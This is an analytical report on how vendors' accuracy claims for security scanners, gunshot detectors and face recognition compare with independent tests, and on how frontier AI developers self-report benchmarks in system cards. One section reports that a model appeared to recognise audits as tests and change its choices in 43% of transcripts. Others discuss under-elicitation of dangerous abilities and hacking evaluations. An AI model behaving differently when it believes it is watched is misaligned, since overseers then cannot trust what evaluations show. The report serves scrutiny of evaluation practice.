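The argument for keeping test results secret, which Evolv also made about its scanner, is that publishing them would help attackers. This argument is stronger for airports because terrorists plan attacks on aircraft for months, and a failure rate of 96%, even without further details, could persuade a group that an attempt was worthwhile. A face recognition system's false match rate for elderly women is of little use to a criminal.

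Secret results can still improve security if the people who read them have the power to fix the problem. In 2017 members of Congress heard the findings in a closed briefing, which one called "disturbing," and TSA accepted all eight recommendations, according to International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures*. But two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA had set no time frames for dealing with weaknesses found in its own covert tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* is the public version of a classified report, with the test results removed. The 2015 leak had a much quicker effect, since TSA's acting head lost his job. The restrictions of 2025 defeated the purpose of the test because they kept the officials who could have corrected the weakness from reading about it.

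More people can use test results when they are published. A police force can use NIST's scores to choose between vendors, and the FTC could quote them in a public complaint against IntelliVision. Nobody outside government can use the airport results to question a scanner maker's advertising. In Britain, police chiefs handled NPL's findings privately for more than a year and went back to the lower threshold. The public learned of the bias only when the Home Office published the report, and of the return to the lower threshold only from the internal documents that Wilding and Boffey described.

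A few years after each round of tests, the Department of Homeland Security could publish the number of tests and the overall failure rate, but withhold the airports, objects and hiding places. Attackers would learn little about current checkpoints, and travelers would have better evidence than leaks from 2015 and 2017 for judging whether screening has improved.

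## Why claims and results diverged, and who had reason to overstate

The table compares the main published claims with what others found. In nearly every row, someone with an interest in a good result paid for the work, supplied the data or decided what to publish.

| Product and claim | What the claim counted | Who tested | Who paid | Who controlled publication | What was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
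| Evolv Express: 2.84 out of 3 | Average score for weapon detection, lights, connectivity and other requirements | NCS4's evaluators | Evolv | NCS4 published one version, and Evolv controlled the other | The unpublished version gave a 53% detection rate for knives |
| CurvePoint Wi-AI: 95% accuracy, 4% false positives | Concealed weapons in a laboratory | CurvePoint | CurvePoint | CurvePoint | "Not near 95%" at a high school, according to its superintendent |
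| ZeroEyes: over 1,000 detections | Correct alerts, apparently including fake guns | ZeroEyes' staff | ZeroEyes | ZeroEyes | No outside count of false alerts or misses |
| ShotSpotter: 97% accuracy | Alerts without an error that a customer reported and the company accepted | Nobody; Edgeworth checked company records | SoundThinking | Edgeworth published, using SoundThinking's data | New York police confirmed 13% of alerts in June 2023 |
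| Flock: over 96% accuracy | Characters read correctly in optimal conditions | Flock | Flock | Flock | 71% of Roseville's alerts had a misread plate |
| IntelliVision: among the most accurate on the market | Not stated | No supporting test, according to the FTC | Nobody | IntelliVision | NIST's published error rates contradicted the claim |
| British police face search: finds the person in over 99% of searches | Searches for people who are in the database | National Physical Laboratory | Home Office | Home Office | At a threshold of 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else |

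(CurvePoint and Flock did not say who ran their tests, so those entries assume that the companies did.)

### How the gaps arose

A buyer could have closed some of these gaps by asking what each percentage was a share of. Flock's 96% is a share of characters, from which a police chief could calculate how few whole plates might be read correctly. SoundThinking's 0.5% false positive rate is a share of alerts, which also makes the product look better.

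A missing threshold is harder to spot. Evolv promised to detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, but its advertising didn't give both error rates for any setting. The Home Office published its 99% figure but refused to disclose the threshold.

Averages hid the worst results. NCS4 averaged its results for knives with its results for status lights. Edgeworth averaged ShotSpotter's results in Manhattan, where the system repeatedly missed its contract target, with results from every other place that uses it.

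Favorable test conditions explain much of CurvePoint's disappointment at Hempfield, and some of Flock's in Roseville. The only cure is a test on site.

Where ground truth is missing, the vendor may not know how accurate its product is either. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* used 911 calls as an outside check on ShotSpotter alerts during a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina. Of 52 serious incidents, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 and residents called 911 for 50. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 60% of all confirmed gunshots. Some of the missed incidents may have happened indoors, where the system isn't supposed to work, and with only 52 incidents, the true detection rate for serious ones could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Even so, that is far below SoundThinking's 97% accuracy figure. The two figures are compatible because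 SoundThinking's method counts every unexplained alert as a success. If a city received 1,000 alerts and reported 26 missed shootings, the accuracy score would still be 1,000 ÷ 1,026, or 97.5%.

Vendors also controlled the reports in different ways. Evolv's evaluators had found the problem with knives, but NCS4 did not publish everything, so buyers did not learn about it. SoundThinking did not need to edit Edgeworth's conclusions because it had already decided which customer complaints counted as errors.

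### Critics' figures that misled

Some ShotSpotter critics have made the opposite mistake. The MacArthur Justice Center's *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* reports that over 21 months in Chicago, 89% of alerts "led police to find no gun-related crime." The figure measures what police found, but the University of Michigan briefing on Detroit repeats it as the share of alerts that "resulted in no gun-related crime," which would mean that nobody had fired a gun.

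In the Chicago inspector general's data, 45,620 of 50,176 alerts had no code for a probable gun crime, and 8,346 of those had no recorded outcome at all. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) overstated this by writing that police found no victim, witness, blood, gun or casings after all 45,620. Their main argument, that customer complaints can't replace testing, doesn't depend on the number. Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* correctly reports that New York's auditors could tie only 13% of alerts to gunfire, but its headline implies that the rest were failures.

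Edgeworth Economics (2022) objected that the MacArthur study covered a period of protests, a pandemic and unprecedented gun violence. It is hard to say how this affected the results. More gunfire should make more alerts correct, but overstretched police may have had less time to look for casings.

SoundThinking (2024) made a broader complaint about such studies in a letter to New York's comptroller. It wrote that the city's audit "measures the wrong thing," because what matters is whether police learn of gunfire in real time, respond quickly and save lives. A city might well agree with this defense of the product's usefulness, but the company advertises its accuracy. The evidence on speed is also mixed. The median police response time in Durham fell by 1.2 minutes, while the Michigan briefing cites research that found no meaningful effect in Detroit.

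### Errors that customers notice

Customers complain about the errors they see, and at a scanner those are nearly all false alarms. In the invented arena, with 10,000 visitors and five guns a night, moving from the low threshold to the high one cuts false alarms from 1,400 a night to 100. It also raises the number of missed guns from one to 14 every 20 nights. The arena would notice the shorter lines on the first night. If one missed gun in 1,000 led to a shooting that somebody traced back to the entrance, the arena would learn of a miss about once in 1,400 nights, or once in four years if it opened every night.

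A scanner company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to favor fewer alarms, even if more weapons get through. Utica's schools raised their scanners' sensitivity only after a stabbing.

Gunshot detector vendors have the opposite incentive, because police notice missed shootings more easily than false alerts, and New York's contract penalizes only the misses. End Police Surveillance's *Research Findings* says that ShotSpotter's contracts encourage the company to report loud noises as gunfire. That criticism is fair for New York's formula, but the campaign applies it to the company's contracts in general. In both markets, vendors lose least by allowing more of the errors that their customers can't see.

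Successes are easier to see and advertise than failures. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms, a result any vendor would be glad to use in its marketing.

Buyers seldom challenge vendors' accuracy claims. A school buys a scanner partly to reassure parents, and a superintendent has little to gain from sending a tester through it with a knife. An alert would change nothing, but a miss would force the district to explain a purchase that may have cost millions. Long contracts make this worse, because the vendor's claims influence the decision to buy and most of the evidence arrives after the district has signed.

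Testers can also have reasons to please vendors. NCS4 received a fee and sponsorship from Evolv. SoundThinking hired Edgeworth's firms for three rounds of audits, each of which reported accuracy above 97%. Nothing suggests that Edgeworth miscalculated, but a consultant who insisted on live test shots might not have been hired again. Critics have interests too. IPVM sells subscriptions, lawyers need clients, and campaigners need striking numbers, so the denominators behind their figures need checking as well.

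### What a SAFETY Act designation certifies

Evolv and ZeroEyes both advertise a "SAFETY Act designation" from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The name refers to the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, which limits how much a company can owe if terrorists attack a place its product was protecting. The law is meant to encourage security at privately owned sites without federal mandates, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Deep Dive on The SAFETY Act*.

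Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. If that amount is $50 million and an attack leads to $500 million in claims, the seller owes at most $50 million. According to DHS, victims also can sue only in federal court and can't win punitive damages. The department's *SAFETY Act for Liability Protection Fact Sheet* explains that buyers benefit too, because victims may not bring similar claims against them. A stadium gets this protection with any designated scanner, however well it performs.

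Certification, a higher level, also lets the seller use a legal defense normally available to government contractors. A lower level covers products still undergoing tests. No court had tested the law's protections by late 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015).

All of this applies only to an "act of terrorism." The legal definition requires an unlawful act that causes harm through methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides what qualifies. A mass shooting might qualify, but one student stabbing another almost certainly wouldn't, so the designation is unlikely to protect Evolv from the lawsuits over the stabbings in Utica and Killeen. For most school violence, the designation is useful to the vendor only as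 advertising.

A DHS designation is weak evidence of accuracy. DHS's *FAQs* say that an application for a detector typically includes its probability of detection and false alarm rate in a realistic environment. The department has approved more than 1,000 technologies, but it has also complained that more and more applications lack enough information to evaluate, so its reviewers evidently don't approve everything. However, they judge only the material that the seller submits. In another set of answers, DHS states that it accepts no product samples and has adopted no standards for judging products. A seller without studies can still get approval by offering other evidence that the product works. Applications are confidential, so a school can't look up the detection rate that DHS saw.

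DHS says that a designation is not an endorsement and that sellers must not refer to it in misleading ways, but it also gives them an official mark to display. Evolv praises its scanner's "pinpointed accuracy" on its web page about the designation. ZeroEyes opened the press release about its 1,000 detections by mentioning its own designation. According to IPVM, when Evolv's chief executive presented the NCS4 score to investors, he also cited the designation as "further validation of our technological and market lead."

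In February 2024, Evolv described its DHS SAFETY Act designation as an example of recent "third party testing." It later amended the statement to reflect that DHS evaluates other evidence and conducts no new test, according to a BBC News report republished by 21st Century Chronicle. In June 2026, the company announced a designation for its bag scanner as well, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026).

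### Why silence doesn't give bad products away

In theory, the market could solve the problem without a regulator. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that sellers of good products will disclose their quality, and that buyers will then assume the worst about any seller who doesn't.

Suppose five companies sell scanners that detect 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of knives. Each company knows its own rate and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing. Buyers know the five rates but not which company has which.

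| Companies still silent | Rate buyers assume for each | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 50% | 90% and 70% |
| 50%, 30% and 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% and 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | None, because buyers can already infer the rate |

Each disclosure lowers the average rate among the companies that have not disclosed theirs, which gives the next company a reason to disclose, until buyers know every company's rate.

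The argument fails if buyers can't check the figures. The company with the 10% scanner will also announce 90%, so sensible buyers will ignore the announcements and assume 50% for everyone. The best company then earns nothing extra by building a better scanner or paying to prove it is better, and would do at least as well to spend the money on salespeople.

Penalties for deceptive claims help limit overstatement. The FTC brought its case against Evolv soon after Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it. But a vendor can obey the law and still publish an accurate figure that doesn't measure what buyers need to know, as Flock may have done with its figure for characters. Buyers who understood vendors' incentives would assume that an unpublished false alarm rate is high, but many school boards don't know to look for one.

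Silence also tells buyers less when they think a vendor may never have measured its product. Suppose the example included five more companies that are untested and have an average detection rate of 50%. If the companies with 30% and 10% stayed silent too, the seven silent companies would average about 41%, so both weak companies would look better than if they had published. Misses are so hard to measure in this industry that buyers can believe a vendor that says it has no figure.

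Face recognition comes closest to meeting the theory's conditions, because a company that stays out of NIST's tests can't plausibly say that nobody knows how to measure its product.

### What vendors wrote when public agencies asked

American local governments have tried asking vendors directly. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, has a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much relevant information each contained.

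Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the evaluations vendors reported used public data, so outsiders could not repeat them. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." Another answered the performance question by claiming a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write a report, which may be true and useful but does not show how many mistakes the reports contain.

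According to Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the 21 silent vendors should have suffered for their silence, but there is little sign that they did. Vendors generally have to complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members, but the coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound.

The interviews help explain the poor answers. Some vendors saw the form as publicity, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Others feared that competitors would learn their methods through public records requests. Vendors that had built their products on another company's AI model often couldn't answer questions about how that company had trained it. Officials also differed in how much detail they wanted. Some wanted details about training data, but one said, "I don't care about the programming," and asked only how the product would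 solve the problem.

One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't expect a trap. This lends some support to Evolv's preference for private briefings. A vendor may admit more when its competitors can't listen, but the agency still has to trust what the vendor says.

The forms mostly described products such as chatbots and permit software, so they are indirect evidence about weapons scanners. The vendors had also chosen to deal with a group that promotes transparency, so the industry as a whole may disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and tests to evaluate products. They expect similar limits in other voluntary documents, including the model cards in which AI developers describe their own systems.

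### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could do the checking that buyers can't, but not if the auditor's income depends on the result. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with factories that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions during three visits a year and reports to the regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors had probably skipped some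 of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
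- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. This gave the researchers something close to ground truth for both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

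| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms.

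The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or the central pool would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. Auditors may also have become more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise check, though the evidence is tentative. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. They also caution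 that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The team later took the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

NCS4 and Edgeworth, like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, were chosen and paid by the company under review. Scanner makers could instead pay into a common fund, an agency could pick the laboratory at random, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the trials. But Gujarat's regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure and set a limit for each. American schools have no equivalent list of weapons or minimum detection rate, and someone other than the vendors would have to write both. Even a randomly chosen laboratory, if it had used Evolv's own list of requirements, would still have averaged the scores for detecting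 knives with those for status lights.

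## What developers report about their own frontier AI models

The companies that build frontier AI models also produce most of the published evidence about them. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), benchmark scores for these models are mostly self-reported, and independent checks follow weeks to months after a release. By then, millions of people may be using a popular model.

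### What a system card contains

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards, usually published on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and hacking, to vetted customers. The card covers weapons, cyberattacks, honesty, resistance to misuse, the model's ability to do AI research, and ordinary skills such as programming. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

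Developers want high scores on ability benchmarks, such as sets of math problems, because those scores make them look good. On tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, they want low scores, which allow them to release the model with fewer safeguards.

A developer's incentive to put work into elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do, depends on the test. Making little effort on a math benchmark loses the developer a selling point, but making little effort on a weapons test makes the model look safer than it is.

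The number of attempts, for example, can matter a lot. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | One attempt | 8 attempts | 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 93% |

Developers differ in how many attempts they allow a model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI reports whether a model solves a hacking exercise within 12 attempts, Anthropic allows eight on a test of financial software, and many other testers count single attempts. Allowing more attempts is usually more realistic when testing for a dangerous ability, since a criminal who fails can try again.

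### Choices that shape a figure

**Model version.** Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they release. For several biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This is sensible because refusals can hide a model's abilities. But Anthropic suspects that some scientific weaknesses its experts noticed were more pronounced in this version than in the final model, so the experts may have tested a weaker assistant than the one released. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence in the result.

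In a system card, a **threshold** is the level of ability at which the developer promises to treat a model as more dangerous. The developer usually chooses this level. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the company's decision in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate doesn't rule out a factor of 2 or more, although Anthropic's threshold also requires the speedup to last.

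**Omitted tests.** Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. This is a fair reason, since a test that every new model passes reveals little. But without these tests, the decision depends more on staff impressions and on internal measures, many of which Anthropic redacts. Staff impressions can be wrong, and METR suspects that Anthropic's technical staff overestimated in April 2026 when they said an earlier model made them about four times as productive.

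**Test questions seen in training.** A model trained on a test's answers can score well by recalling them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored much lower on programming problems that appeared after their release or training cutoff. Phillips and colleagues described the same problem in fingerprint and face systems, and hidden or new questions are the remedy in both cases. When OpenAI tested whether attackers could trick GPT-6 Astra into giving dangerous help, it generated half of the attacks with a program it had not used in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

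**Models that recognize a test.** A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2, its November model, during automated behavioral audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure this awareness but complains that it barely estimated its effect on the model's behavior.

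Suppose the audits found bad behavior in 1% of all transcripts, and awareness of being tested had prevented all of it in the affected 43%. The rate in the remaining 57% would then be about 1.8%, which is not a large correction. But if the model mainly recognized the scenarios with the strongest incentives to misbehave, its rate of bad behavior in real situations of that kind could be far higher.

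### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Epoch's possible explanations were that OpenAI used better supporting software around the model, gave it more computing time per problem, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's newer one had 290.

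The difference between the problem sets probably can't account for the whole gap. At 25%, o3 would have solved 45 of the original 180 problems. If Epoch's set still contained those 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would have scored 45 ÷ 290, or 15.5%. The remaining five or six points must then have come from the model or the way the testers ran it.

OpenAI's reply supports that explanation. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the released model was "tuned for speed." *Behind the Numbers* (GizmoTechGuru, 2025) notes that OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch's later result. The 25% was a real result, but it came from a setup that customers could not buy.

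If the test had measured dangerous abilities, a developer that published only the 10% figure and not the 25% would have understated the danger. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each launch benchmark twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both scores.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and funded 300 of the problems, and acknowledged that Epoch had not explained the relationship clearly enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch held back a separate set. OpenAI's funding of Epoch resembles Evolv's payments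 to NCS4, but Epoch ran the later test itself and published a score well below OpenAI's headline figure.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

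The model that scored 1417 was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to its rankings, TechCrunch reported that month. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, but many readers thought the released model had earned the score. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom versions and that developers were free to customize the one it had released.

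*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) then identified 43 private models that Meta had been trying out on LMArena, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for images, by repeatedly collecting data from the site. As in NIST's tests, the best score among many versions is partly due to luck.

If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of the time, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together. Luck of this size is unlikely to explain a fall from second to 32nd. The tuning for conversation is a better explanation, and it matters because voters choose the answer they like, which may not be the correct one.

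LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a company that submitted more of them was not being unfair to the others. That is a reasonable answer to Meta's competitors, but it doesn't help a customer who sees one rating and doesn't know that it is the best of 27.

### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic also said that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers could use). The company gave selected organizations the model to secure their own systems, in a program called Project Glasswing.

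Other researchers could not test the model themselves, and some were suspicious. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know what role humans had played in finding the flaws.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and writing an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw), two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

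For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch concluded that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5. Some skeptics had found the two models nearly equal because they looked at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

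*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar result, calling the model a step up over earlier ones. Mythos Preview completed a difficult simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it in 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. As the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute also couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

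The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and produced four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. However, curl is an unusually hard case, so this result is weak evidence about how the model performs on less carefully checked software.

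In June, the security firm VulnCheck found 27 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories. In its five-month review, VulnCheck called AI tools incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities, but it found many discrepancies in the developers' published data, which still covered only a small fraction of the findings.

Anthropic replies that human review limits the pace. Its public dashboard has listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This is a good measure of alert precision because the firms checked each of those findings. It may not apply to the other 31,590, particularly if Anthropic sent the firms the most convincing ones first.

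The count of fixes gives only a minimum for the number of real flaws, just as the count of shootings that police confirm after ShotSpotter alerts gives a minimum for real shootings. A real flaw can wait months for a busy volunteer to repair it. The 6,009 confirmed findings make Anthropic's "thousands" believable if enough of them are severe, but they don't show that earlier models would have missed those flaws.

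*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a passage from the system card in which Anthropic wrote that staff had credited the model with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. When others followed up, each contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought.

### When an outside test agrees

Outside tests often confirm developers' scores. Epoch AI ran many models through GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that most results closely matched the developers' own figures and that systematic overestimation was rare.

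The agreement is notable because testers ask the questions differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that they use different instructions, answer formats and settings for how random a model's answers are. These choices sometimes affect scores. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish theirs.

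A developer that inflated its GPQA score would expect to be caught, because each question has one correct option and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test in an afternoon. Face recognition companies are in a similar position because of NIST's tests. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the 25% reported for o3, because the setup that produced it was not on sale.

### What current cards disclose

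The newest cards describe their methods more openly than most scanner advertising does. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states which version it used for each group of tests and reports unfavorable results. The model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. Anthropic also judged one test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the simulated targets might not respond as people would.

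According to its published change log, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health benchmark scores on September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing the model, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. It had earlier added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Google, which publishes safety reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack. Gemini 3 Pro is older than Mythos Preview and the current Gemini 4. The security company Irregular built the test and told Epoch that the results reported by different developers are comparable. Meta's Muse Spark also scored 0%, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. A shared test from an outside company is more useful than a private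 one, but a score of 0% is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, and the number of attempts and the tools used still matter.

Outside testers also contribute to the cards. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 for Anthropic, and Gray Swan, a company that simulates attacks on AI systems, tested how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR wrote the first draft of its summary without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

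Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so the scores being compared may come from different setups. Developers that let anyone download their models often do this too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 of their technical reports and found that 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Developers reran the competing models under one setup for only eight of the reports, and only eight reports included any test by an outsider.

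### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and benchmark scores are among the first things these groups see about a model. Developers publish the scores at launch, when interest is greatest. A correction four months later, like Epoch's for o3, reaches far fewer people, and by then the company may have a better model to talk about.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance. The company then had to encrypt saved versions of the model, monitor all its work with software tools and pause internal projects that did not comply. Such requirements give developers a reason not to search too hard for other dangerous abilities.

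OpenAI applied the label anyway, and Anthropic publicized its model's hacking skills, so developers don't always choose the reassuring answer. Developers can also benefit commercially from a reputation for danger. A company that calls its model too powerful to release is advertising the model's power, and Anthropic sells a product, Claude Security, that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in customers' software. Developers could therefore overstate or understate dangerous abilities, whereas a school can assume that any errors in a scanner maker's claims about missed knives will understate the problem.

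### California's duty not to mislead

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

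The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Larger companies may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a larger company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

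The definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's math score and Meta's rating would fall outside that definition, but general laws against deceptive advertising, such as the one the FTC used against Evolv, could still apply.

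A low score on a weapons test could fall within the definition. A developer would struggle to defend presenting the score as the most its model could do if it knew that its testers had used a weakened version. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a company that sincerely believed a weak test was sound, since the act sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't require an independent test. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe and justify what they removed.

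### How far the comparison with scanners goes

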